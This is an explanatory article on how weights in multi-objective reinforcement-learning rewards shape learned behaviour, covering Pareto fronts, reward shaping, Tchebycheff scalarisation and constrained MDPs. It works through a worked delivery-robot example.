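# Setting the weights in multi-objective reward functions, and what fixed trade-offs do to learned behaviour

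## Rewards as weighted sums

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. It repeats this, often millions of times. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses actions. The agent might control a robot arm or a car, or it might be a language model writing an answer.

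Training aims at a high return, which is the total reward over a whole episode (one delivery, one game, one answer). Many set-ups make later rewards count for less. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away contributes about 37% of its value to the return. The return is a plain sum of the rewards when γ = 1.

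All of this needs a single number at each step, and most real tasks have several aims. Take a robot that delivers parcels along city pavements. Its owner wants it to be fast, to drive smoothly (parcels break) and to keep clear of pedestrians. The usual solution is to measure each of these separately, multiply each measurement by a number, and add:

R = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + wₙ·rₙ

Each r is a reward term and each w is its weight. The expression is a weighted sum, also called a linear scalarisation. It remains the default even in research on handling several objectives at once. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews seemingly different methods, from population search to constrained optimisation, and argues that many of them still rely on this sum.

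Some invented numbers show what the weights do. Suppose the robot loses reward for minutes on the road, for jolts (hard braking or swerving) and for close passes (coming within half a metre of a pedestrian). A fast trip takes 10 minutes, with 6 jolts and 2 close passes. A slow trip takes 16 minutes, with 2 jolts and no close passes. Set the weights at 1 per minute, 0.5 per jolt and 1 per close pass, and ignore discounting:

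- Fast trip: −(1 × 10) − (0.5 × 6) − (1 × 2) = −15
- Slow trip: −(1 × 16) − (0.5 × 2) − (1 × 0) = −17

With a weight of 1 on close passes, the fast trip scores higher. Raising that weight to 3, with everything else unchanged, lowers the fast trip's score to −19 while the slow trip stays at −17, so the slow trip now scores higher. The two trips tie at −17 when the weight is exactly 2. Training therefore rewards the robot for brushing past people if the weight is below 2, and for hanging back if it is above 2.

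The designer can do this arithmetic on whole trips, even though the robot receives its reward step by step, because weighting each step's rewards and then adding them up gives the same answer as adding up each term and then weighting the totals. A less convenient property of addition is that every term counts regardless of the others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language models, describes a reward made of correctness plus a weighted bonus for grounding answers in evidence, minus weighted penalties for cost, redundancy and number of actions. The bonus and the penalties applied whether or not the answer was right. Similarly, a delivery robot with a bonus for smooth driving would receive it even on a trip where the parcel never arrives.

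### Units, size and exchange rates

Multiplying all three of the robot's weights by ten changes the trips' scores under the first setting to −150 and −170 but keeps their order. Only the ratios between weights matter. Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, takes from utility theory the result that multiplying the whole reward by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. A footnote in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) adds the condition that the learning method is un-regularised. Many current methods are regularised, meaning that they add a term of their own to the reward, such as a bonus for varying the agent's choices. That term does not grow when the rewards grow, so the overall size of the weights acts as one more weight.

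Each ratio is an exchange rate. With weights of 3 per close pass and 1 per minute, the robot should accept up to three extra minutes to avoid one close pass. At 0.5 per jolt, avoiding a jolt is worth thirty seconds. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, use a mine as their example: each objective is the number of kilos of one mineral, each weight is that mineral's price per kilo, and the weighted sum is the market value of everything dug up. (With discounting, the rate holds only between things that happen at the same moment. A close pass a hundred steps ahead costs about a third of what it would cost now.)

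A weight is meaningful only relative to the unit of the quantity it multiplies. Suppose an engineer changes the robot's clock from minutes to seconds without adjusting the weights. The fast trip now scores −609 and the slow trip −961, and to maximise its reward, the robot should accept a delay of only three seconds, instead of three minutes, to avoid a close pass. The engineer has unintentionally made close passes to pedestrians count sixty times less relative to time.

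This mistake is easy to make because reward terms seldom come in comparable units. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, give the example of a vacuuming robot whose terms might be square feet cleaned, kilowatt-hours used and newtons of force in the motors. In a very small test with three possible actions and two objectives, they trained with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, then 0.9 and 0.1, then 0.1 and 0.9, and got a different action each time, as intended. Then they multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20 without changing the weights. Every setting now led to the action that was best for the first objective, including the setting meant to favour the second. In a larger test, with a simulated humanoid learning to run, they made the energy penalty ten times bigger, and the policies trained on weighted sums no longer ran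 well. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) states as a formal corollary that the direction in which a weighted sum pushes learning depends on the relative magnitudes of the objectives, which are arbitrary.

One fix is to scale the terms to a common size before adjusting their weights to reflect priorities. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) initially sets each weight to one divided by the standard deviation of that reward, measured on about 5% of the training data, so that rewards that vary more get smaller weights. It then multiplies the weight for staying on topic by 2 and the weight for length by 1. The researchers chose the 2 based on the model's performance on development data, so it does not simply express a priority.

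*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) instead rescales each return to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values seen so far in training. This can change the trade-off between objectives even when the weights stay fixed. If the worst trip so far had 10 close passes, one close pass takes up a tenth of the scale. After a trip with 40, it takes up a fortieth, so a close pass counts only a quarter as much as before.

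A term's effect also depends on how often the agent receives it. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trained simulated human arms to operate interfaces. In a task where the agent could earn a success bonus repeatedly within one trial, smaller bonus weights worked better, and the researchers suspect this was because the bonuses accumulated. But the exact weight did not always matter much. Any weight from 0.125 to 1 gave good results in that task. In another task, where the bonus came once per trial, any weight from 0.5 to 100 gave perfect accuracy when there was no penalty for effort.

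Even when the objectives have comparable units and sizes, a weight sets only how the reward trades one objective against another, and doesn't determine how much of each the learned policy achieves. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that doubling the weight on a power station's output will not in general double the output. Raising an objective's weight can even lower its score. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model learned to write process models, which are formal descriptions of how a piece of work proceeds, under a reward for syntax, meaning and readability. The syntax score was 0.926 with equal weights, but 0.662 when syntax got 60% of the weight. A perfect optimiser could not produce this drop, because giving an objective more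 weight never makes the best policy achieve less of it. If the score and the reward measured the same thing, the training must have settled on a policy well short of the best one for its own reward.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suspect that people tune weights by trial and error partly because they have no principled way to compare different units. They suggest expressing every term in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. Government agencies already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. At that figure, a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of killing someone is worth $11.60. If a minute of the delivery robot's time costs 20 cents, that reduction justifies up to 58 minutes of delay. Other terms are harder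 to price. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in jail, and Knox and colleagues see no obvious conversion between them.

Leaving a term out of the reward is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. If a self-driving car's reward covers progress but not the passengers' comfort, then accelerating hard to save a second increases the reward, however nauseous it makes the passengers.

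### The Pareto front

Setting weights is a way of choosing among the policies that the agent could learn, so the table first shows unweighted averages per trip for four policies, using invented figures. The last three columns show the weighted score when the penalty for a close pass is 1, 2 or 3 and the other weights are the same as before.

| Policy | Minutes | Jolts | Close passes | Score at 1 | Score at 2 | Score at 3 |
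|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 10 | 6 | 2 | **−15** | −17 | −19 |
| Even | 12 | 5 | 1 | −15.5 | **−16.5** | −17.5 |
| Careful | 16 | 2 | 0 | −17 | −17 | **−17** |
| Erratic | 14 | 6 | 1 | −18 | −19 | −20 |

Erratic is a bad policy whatever the owner cares about, because Even is quicker and has fewer jolts, with the same number of close passes. Even Pareto-dominates Erratic, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal when no other available policy is better on one objective without being worse on another. Brisk, Even and Careful are all Pareto optimal, and together they make up the Pareto front.

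Erratic does not rank first under any set of positive weights. Each of the other three policies ranks first under one of the weightings shown, but some fronts contain policies that no set of weights can pick out. The first four columns don't settle which of the three is right, because that depends on how much delay a pedestrian's comfort is worth, a judgement made by whoever sets the weights.

Hayes and colleagues object to combining objectives into a single reward. Their example is a reservoir, where releasing water serves farmers downstream and storing it raises the risk of floods. An engineer who writes a single reward for the dam has to guess both the government's preferences and how the weights will change behaviour. Hayes and colleagues would rather compute the range of good policies and let the people responsible choose from it. They add that a single total makes mistakes hard to diagnose.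 If a household robot smashes a vase, it is much more useful to learn that swerving would have raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point than that it would have lowered the expected return by 3.451.

### Goal terms and shaping terms

So far every term has stood for something the owner wants, but many rewards also contain terms meant to help the agent learn. If the only reward comes when the parcel arrives, an untrained robot may wander for a very long time without receiving any, so designers add hints along the way, a practice called reward shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the classical arrangement, in which the hints supplement the task reward and the original objective remains the measure of success.

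A trade-off means something different for a goal term than for a shaping term. Knox and colleagues compare one of each for a self-driving car. Fuel cost is a goal term. If its weight is right, taking a little longer to save fuel improves the overall outcome, and the car will still avoid a crash when doing so uses more fuel. A penalty for changing lanes is a shaping term, a rule of thumb about good driving. A car that sacrifices a real goal to avoid the penalty makes the outcome worse, for instance by staying in its lane beside a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

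There is a safe way to give hints, and Ng, Harada and Russell found it. Choose a function Φ that assigns a number to each state (for the delivery robot, perhaps minus the distance to the destination). Each time the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Over an episode the intermediate values cancel in pairs. If Φ is zero at the end, all that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which no action can alter, so the best policy stays the same. A robot that drives in a circle gets back what it paid and no more. The paper also proves a converse: any other kind of added term may change the best policy unless the designer knows something more about the task.

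Most hints used in practice do not have this form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by language models, does not claim that its own generated rewards do, and notes that a bonus given at every step can favour longer episodes or delay finishing. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate like this, but it can still change which route is best.

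Tuning therefore has different effects on the two kinds of term. Multiplying Φ by a constant gives another valid Φ, so the weight on a safe hint affects how fast the agent learns but not which policy is best, whereas changing the weight on a goal term changes the task. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for shaping terms, but accept it for goal terms only when watching the agent has taught the designers something about what they want. The two kinds are not always easy to tell apart. For example, smoothness is a goal term if jolts break parcels, but a shaping term if it is included only because smooth drivers tend to be safe.

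### How the weights get set

The most familiar method is to set the weights by hand, by training an agent, watching how it behaves, adjusting the weights and repeating. *Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation* (2025) uses this method for a language model that screens job applicants. A second method, part of a field called AutoRL, automates the loop by training many agents with different weights and keeping the weights whose agent does best on an outer objective, a separate measure of success that a person must still choose. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the weights that would explain people's behaviour, so the trade-off depends on whose behaviour is used. A fourth method adjusts a weight during training to meet a limit or target, which the designer chooses instead of the weight. In *JudgePanel* (2026), for example, a term's weight rises quickly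 when its score falls below a target and decreases slowly once the score is above it.

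## What theory says a fixed set of weights can select

All four methods give the agent a weighted sum, and a weighted sum cannot select every sensible policy. Suppose the delivery robot can learn only three policies, with invented scores for speed and safety (higher is better). Policy A drives fast through the crowd and scores (10, 0). Policy C moves slowly behind everyone and scores (0, 10). Policy B compromises and scores (4, 4). B is safer than A and faster than C, so no policy dominates another and all three are Pareto optimal.

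Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the weights here add up to 1, with w on speed and 1 − w on safety. A then scores 10w, C scores 10(1 − w), and B scores 4 whatever w is. Bold type marks the best of these three. The last column shows what B would score at (6, 6), a better compromise.

| Speed weight | A (10, 0) | B (4, 4) | C (0, 10) | B at (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 4 | **7** | 6 |
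| 0.45 | 4.5 | 4 | **5.5** | 6 |
| 0.5 | **5** | 4 | **5** | 6 |
| 0.55 | **5.5** | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 0.7 | **7** | 4 | 3 | 6 |

If B, the compromise, scores (4, 4), no weight selects it, because the better of A and C always has a weighted score of at least 5. The best policy is C when the speed weight is below 0.5 and A when it is above, so the safety score drops straight from 10 to 0 as the weight passes 0.5.

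At (6, 6), B has the highest score when the speed weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. C scores higher below that range, and A scores higher above it. Whether B can win depends on which side of the straight line from A to C it falls on, and that line passes through (5, 5). On a chart of speed against safety, all points with the same weighted score also form a straight line. Maximising the score means sliding that line outwards until it touches only the last policy or policies. These never include a policy in a dent between two others, so no fixed weights select it.

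The option that people prefer may be one that no fixed set of weights can select. Roijers and colleagues extend their mining example to an owner choosing between three sites: one has only the first mineral, one has only the second, and one has smaller quantities of both. The owner might want the third site because it would partly satisfy two groups of clients, even if no pair of prices would make its output the most valuable.

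### Randomised policies

A, B and C are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A stochastic policy can choose at random. If the robot tosses a coin before each trip, racing on heads and creeping on tails, its average score is (5, 5), which is better than B's (4, 4) on both objectives. Racing with any probability strictly between 40% and 60%, and creeping otherwise, also beats B on both. So if the robot can randomise, B is no longer Pareto optimal, and the owner loses nothing on average by being unable to select it.

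An agent can also mix actions without randomising, by alternating between them. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example that White published in 1982, with one state and three actions that give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the discount factor is above 0.5, alternating between the first two actions beats always taking the third on both objectives. At 0.9, the returns are about (15.8, 14.2) for alternating and (10, 10) for the third action. To alternate, the agent has to remember which action it took last.

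The coin toss illustrates a general theorem. In any task with finitely many states and actions, the average returns of all possible policies, including stochastic ones, fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents (with two objectives, usually a polygon). Each corner is the average return of some deterministic policy. Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the average returns with all weights positive.

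Several groups have proved parts of this. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) showed that the shape is convex even for policies that depend only on the current state. For more than a decade, researchers had believed it was irregular and had blamed weighted sums for failing to find good policies. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proved that the shape is a polytope, and that weighted sums reach every Pareto-optimal policy if stochastic policies are available but can miss some if only deterministic ones are. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) also identified the corners as deterministic policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) extended the result to tasks where costs are averaged over time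 instead of discounted.

The proof in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) counts how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying each count by the reward for that action and adding up the results gives the return. The agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives there, so the counts must satisfy a set of linear equations. The possible counts therefore form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, and the policies at its corners never randomise. Returns are linear in the counts, so the possible returns also form a polytope. Because this shape has no dents, a straight line (or a plane, with three objectives) can touch it at any point of the front without cutting through it, and the slope gives the weights.

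One of the theorem's conditions is that all the weights must be positive. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, two actions give rewards of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). If all the weight is on the first objective, the actions tie, even though the second action is better on the second objective.

The objectives must also share the same physics, so that each action has the same effects under all of them. This condition fails if the owner wants one policy that does well on both dry pavement and ice, and treats these as two objectives. Grand-Clément shows that the returns achievable by policies that depend only on the current state may then form a non-convex set, and that policies with memory can do better. Finding the best policy for two equally weighted objectives becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves all such problems efficiently.

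A randomised policy may also not be acceptable. Roijers and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss may be inappropriate. The robot's average of (5, 5) has a similar drawback, since half of its trips still score 0 for safety. If the owner insists on the same behaviour every time, B is still Pareto optimal, but no fixed set of weights can select it.

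### Ties along a flat face

Suppose the owner does accept the coin toss and wants (5, 5). Only weights of 0.5 and 0.5 make (5, 5) optimal, because with any other weights the best policy is A or C alone. But at 0.5 and 0.5, A, C and every mixture of them score 5, so training could return any of them.

The theorem guarantees only that each Pareto-optimal policy is one of the best for some weights, not that training will choose it over the others that are equally good at those weights. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, work through this problem with the three actions from White's example. At equal weights, a standard method settles on either the first or the second action and so earns nothing on one objective. An even mixture of the two would earn 1.5 per step on each objective, but its weighted sum is the same.

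Lu and colleagues point out that almost all weights select a policy at a corner of the front. The exceptions are so exact that a tiny numerical error also leads to a corner, and even the exact weights would give an arbitrary policy from the flat face. Sampling many weights does not solve this because, as Li and colleagues note, the sample has almost no chance of including the weights that correspond to some parts of the front.

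### Plateaus and switches

The corners explain why a designer can change the weights a good deal and see no change in behaviour. Lu and colleagues use an example with two states and two actions in each. Working through their numbers from the first state gives three policies at the corners of the front:

| Weight on first objective | First return | Second return |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | 4 | 8.5 |
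| Between 1/6 and 1/2 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Above 1/2 | 12.5 | 2 |

Doubling the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 has no effect, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 reduces the second objective's return by three quarters. The switch at 1/6 is much smaller, reducing that return by only half a point.

Each switch in this example changes the agent's action in just one of the two states. Li and colleagues prove that, barring coincidences in the task's numbers, neighbouring corners differ in the action for just one state. Changing one action can matter a great deal (the robot might turn into the market instead of the back lane) or hardly at all. Luo and Pappas apply their version of the result to a sensor that spends energy whenever it transmits an estimate. Every corner of the front is a threshold rule for when to transmit, so each switch moves the threshold by one step. In a task with many closely spaced corners,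 behaviour would seem to change almost smoothly as someone adjusted the weights. The theorem doesn't limit the size of a jump, and experimenters have seen large ones in trained agents.

The learned behaviour can change abruptly without a jump in the total reward. In the A, B, C example, C earns 5.1 when the speed weight is 0.49, and A earns 5.1 when it is 0.51. A plot of the best total reward against the weight is an unbroken line with a bend where the robot switches from creeping to racing. Park and colleagues prove that the best total reward is always a convex, piecewise-linear function of the weights, meaning it consists of straight stretches joined at bends. The slope depends on the returns of the best policy, so it stays constant until another policy becomes the best.

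Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, gives a more general bound. If no reward changes by more than ε, the best achievable return changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. No such bound exists for the policy, because an arbitrarily small change in reward can break a tie. Ties are common for language models, since many different answers can be equally correct. If a short answer and a long one earn the same reward for correctness, even a very small length penalty makes the short one best. Making the penalty ten times larger has no further effect on that choice, but it may affect others where brevity and correctness conflict.

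A weighted sum also has no diminishing returns. Improving the robot's safety score from 0 to 1 adds as much to the total as improving it from 9 to 10. Many owners would value the first improvement more, which is one reason to prefer B at (4, 4) to either extreme.

Weighted sums can still produce balanced behaviour when the task itself has diminishing returns. When B is at (6, 6), moving from A to B gains six points of safety and loses four of speed, while moving from B to C gains only four points of safety and loses six of speed. With equal weights, the first move raises the weighted sum and the second lowers it, so B scores highest. This balance depends on the options available to the robot, and the same weights would select an extreme if it had the highest weighted sum.

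### Two ways to regain control

One remedy is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices, to the weighted sum. Suppose the robot chooses between A, B and C at the start of each trip, with an entropy bonus of strength 1. At equal weights, it chooses A 42% of the time, C 42% and B 16%. A's share rises to 63% when the speed weight is 0.55 and to 79% when it is 0.6. The robot's behaviour now changes gradually with the weights instead of jumping, and each setting of the weights has a single best policy.

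This control lowers the robot's average at equal weights from (5, 5) to about (4.8, 4.8), because the robot sometimes chooses B. Lu and colleagues prove that a bonus of this kind makes the outcome change continuously with the weights, and Xu proves a similar result. Lu and colleagues also tested such a bonus with neural networks on four simulated walking and running bodies. Their method did better than the three they compared it with and trained more stably than the closest alternative. On the one-legged hopper, the strongest bonus they tried lowered the final performance.

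The other remedy, Tchebycheff scalarisation, replaces the weighted sum altogether. First find the best return that any policy could achieve on each objective by itself. Then judge a policy by how far it falls short of these ideals, counting only the worst weighted shortfall:

T = the largest of λᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ) over all objectives i

Here Vᵢ is the policy's return on objective i, zᵢ is the best possible return on that objective plus a very small margin, and λᵢ is the objective's weight. Training aims to minimise T.

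For the robot, the ideal is (10, 10). This example leaves out the small margin and sets both weights to 0.5. A falls 10 short on safety, so its T is 5, and C's is also 5. B falls 6 short on each objective, so its T is 3 and B is selected. B is the compromise that no weighted sum could select, but here it is the best of the three for any speed weight between 0.375 and 0.625. The choice still jumps at those two points.

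If the robot may randomise, the control becomes finer. At equal weights the even mixture of A and C has a T of 2.5 and beats everything else. With a speed weight of 0.7, the best policy races on 70% of trips and averages (7, 3), where both weighted shortfalls are 2.1. Every point on the line from A to C has its own weights. Qiu and colleagues prove that suitable weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy in this way, whether or not the agent may randomise. (A hard limit on an objective, such as a minimum average safety score of 5, could also pick out the even mixture.)

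Luo and Pappas consider any overall measure of the average returns that improves whenever one objective improves and the others stay the same. They show that the best policy under such a measure is a mixture of at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives. If the two objectives are speed and safety, the mixture needs at most two deterministic policies.

The weights in Tchebycheff scalarisation depend on the units of the objectives, as those in a weighted sum do. The method can also produce ties between a good policy and one that is worse on some objective, because it counts only the largest shortfall. Roijers and colleagues use a version with a small extra term that breaks such ties.

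A more serious difficulty is that the agent cannot receive T one step at a time. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which the ideal is (3, 3) and the agent earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0). Its total matches the ideal, so it has no shortfall, but each step judged separately has a weighted shortfall of 1.5. Most reinforcement-learning methods assume that the value of an episode is the sum of the values of its steps, so they can't optimise T directly.

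Qiu and colleagues get around this by training the policy on a weighted sum whose internal weights keep shifting towards the objective with the largest weighted shortfall. Their algorithm must also learn the best possible return on each objective, and it works only for stochastic policies. They leave an efficient method for deterministic policies as an open problem.

Experimental results are mixed. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained simple agents with both kinds of scoring over a grid of weights. In one task, which has a front that curves inwards, a submarine collected treasure, and the more valuable treasure was further away. In the other, an agent collected shapes in four rooms. The results depended heavily on the task and the shape of its front. With both kinds of scoring, the agents often lost good policies they had found earlier in training. The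 agents applied the Tchebycheff formula (spelled "Chebyshev" in the paper) to each choice of action, a shortcut that does not guarantee a Pareto-optimal policy.

### Policies learned by neural networks

The theorems describe the best possible policy, which a neural network only approximates, but one guarantee still holds in a weaker form. If the weights add up to 1 and training gets within 0.5 of the best weighted score, no other policy can be more than 0.5 better on every objective at once. This is true for any kind of policy and any shape of front.

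The switch between A and C is no longer sharp if training only gets close to the best score. Suppose training reliably gets within 0.5 of the best score in the A, B, C example. For speed weights between 0.475 and 0.525, the scores of A and C differ by less than 0.5, so training could produce either, perhaps depending on the run's random numbers. B, at (4, 4), always scores at least 1 point below the best. Training this accurate would never settle on B, but training that fell short by more than a point might. A compromise in a trained agent therefore does not prove that the weights selected it.

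There is little reason to expect perfectly flat plateaus either. Changing the weights changes every step of training, even when the best policy stays the same, so an imperfect learner may learn a slightly different policy. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions. For a robot that can drive at any speed, the Pareto front may be a smooth curve, where a small change in weight produces a small change in behaviour.

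A network that is too narrow can bring back the dents that randomising removed. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) studied simple linear networks that make predictions for several tasks through one shared layer. When the layer is narrower than the number of tasks, the tasks have to share its limited capacity, and a well-balanced solution can lie in a dent that no weights reach. When the layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, the network can achieve its best result on every task at once, with any positive weights. More capacity would not remove a real conflict between speed and safety, but it might allow one network to represent a good mixture of racing and creeping. Hu and colleagues suggest randomising as a remedy, and the robot's owner could train two networks and toss a coin to choose between them.

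In practice, an agent may never learn the policies that require randomisation. Lu and colleagues observe that most reinforcement-learning algorithms favour deterministic policies, which unintentionally rules out nearly all of the front. The original result about A, B and C is therefore a better guide to such an agent than the polytope theorem.

Changing the formula does not reliably solve the problem for neural networks either. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation tasks for policies that take the weights as an input, found a smoothed version of Tchebycheff scalarisation more robust than weighted sums on fronts with dents. It still performed poorly when the front also had gaps, and the agents could get stuck in local solutions. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* tried several nonlinear formulas inside PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and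 reports failures despite their theoretical appeal. PPO limits the size of each update with a rule that treats the training signal as fixed and linear, but one of the formulas keeps changing how much each objective counts during training.

For large networks, theorists often aim for a weaker guarantee called Pareto stationarity, which means that no small adjustment to the network would improve every objective at once. A policy can meet this condition and still be far from the Pareto front. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted Chebyshev scoring to look for a range of Pareto-stationary policies.

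## What theory says no fixed set of weights can express

Owners often state what they want as a limit on each objective rather than a rate for trading one against another. Suppose the delivery robot can learn only A, which scores (10, 0) for speed and safety, and C, which scores (0, 10). The owner asks for an average of at least 5 on both. Only a half-and-half mixture achieves this, but no fixed weights make it the single best option. Equal weights give it the same score as A and C, and any other weights give one of those two a higher score.

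### Limits and multipliers

The standard way to write down such a request is a constrained Markov decision process. This is a reinforcement-learning task with several rewards, in which the agent maximises its return on one of them while keeping its returns on the others at or above certain limits:

maximise V₀ subject to Vᵢ ≥ cᵢ for each limit i

V₀ is the policy's return on the main objective, Vᵢ is its return on another objective, and cᵢ is the limit for that objective. In the robot example, the problem is to maximise speed while keeping the average safety score at 5 or above, and the solution is again the half-and-half mixture.

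Many algorithms turn the limits back into weights. They give each limit a multiplier λᵢ, and train the policy to maximise

L = V₀ + Σ λᵢ(Vᵢ − cᵢ)

While the multipliers stay still, this is an ordinary weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on speed and λ on safety. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

λ ← λ − η(V − c), or 0 if that is negative

Here η is a step size. The safety weight rises while safety is below its limit and falls while safety is above it.

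The designer chooses the limit but not the exchange rate, which depends on what the robot can do. A scores 10 and C scores 10λ, so they tie when λ is 1. If a better motor raised A's speed score to 20, the tie would move to λ = 2, and a point of safety would be worth two points of speed.

For any λ, the best achievable L is at least as high as the best result within the limits. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the two are equal at the right multipliers if the rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. In the robot's case, the best achievable L is the larger of 10 − 5λ and 5λ. It is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 5, the best average speed with a safety score of at least 5. The proof relies on the same dent-free shape as the polytope theorem, so it needs randomised policies. If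 the robot had to use either A or C without randomising between them, its best speed within the limit would be 0, but the lowest value of the best achievable L would still be 5.

The match can also fail when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a gap that disappears without the uncertainty.

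### Why the multiplier swings

Finding the right value does not mean finding the right policy. Start the robot's multiplier at 0.8, with a step size of 0.1, and let each round of training find the best policy for the current weights:

| Round | λ | Best policy | Safety | Average safety so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | C | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | A | 0 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 1.3 | C | 10 | 5 |

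This continues forever. The average over training approaches the limit of 5, but the finished robot either races on every trip or creeps on every trip, depending on when training stops. With a smaller step size of 0.02, the multiplier can alternate between 0.95 and 1.05, where the best L is 5.25, close to the correct value of 5, but the policy still jumps between the two extremes. Paternain and colleagues' convergence theorem for their algorithm applies to this value and does not guarantee that the last policy meets the limits.

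Even with the perfect multiplier, maximising the weighted reward would not guarantee a solution to the constrained problem, as Szepesvári explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). A task with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, so if every solution to the constrained problem randomises, the weighted reward also has optimal policies that do not solve it. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks at random, every strategy breaks even on average, but only picking at random gives the opponent nothing to exploit by changing strategy. Similarly, the right policy for the robot is the one that leaves no reason to change the multiplier.

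Algorithms of this kind usually change the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly. Szepesvári argues for the reverse, so that the multiplier can respond before the policy reaches an extreme. In a simulation with one state, two actions and a limit of one half, the policy settled at the right mixture of actions only when it changed more slowly than the multiplier. Even then it oscillated and converged slowly, and Szepesvári had not seen a complete proof that the approach works.

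Small tasks with known rules do not need multipliers, because a linear program can solve directly for how often the agent should take each action in each state. Szepesvári also cites a result from Eitan Altman's book on constrained Markov decision processes that, with n limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem harder, because checking whether one can meet the limits is NP-hard.

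Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, accept the swinging and use it. Their example is an agent that patrols a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, but no fixed weights single out that policy. If the base has the highest weight, the agent spends half its time there. If one site has the highest weight, the agent stays at that site for ever. If all three weights are equal, every policy ties.

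Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train one policy that takes the multipliers as an input, and they keep updating the multipliers after training. Each multiplier tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on one requirement. If the agent spends too little time at a site, that site's weight rises until the agent goes there. They prove that, under standard conditions, the long-run averages meet the limits with probability 1 and the main objective ends up within a small distance of its best value. That distance shrinks with the step size. With ordinary multiplier training on the same task, the agent also switched between sites, but only after a delay, because the policy had to relearn its behaviour each time the weights changed.

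For the delivery robot, this would mean slow trips after fast ones. An owner who objects to the fast ones needs a limit on each trip. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) compares two ways of including a running safety total in the state. An earlier design by Sootla and colleagues aims to keep every run within the limit by making the reward minus infinity once the total breaks it. The 2026 method uses a bounded penalty based on changes in the total, which makes it possible to bound both the lost reward and the amount of violation.

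### Objectives with different discount factors

Every objective so far has had the same discount factor. Suppose instead that the robot's owner gives speed and pedestrians' goodwill equal weights today, but discounts speed at 0.9 per step and goodwill at 0.99. Seen from today, speed ten steps ahead counts for 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and goodwill for 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, so speed counts about 0.39 times as much as goodwill. If the weights are fixed, the two objectives count equally again when the tenth step arrives, and the robot may abandon a plan it had rated best.

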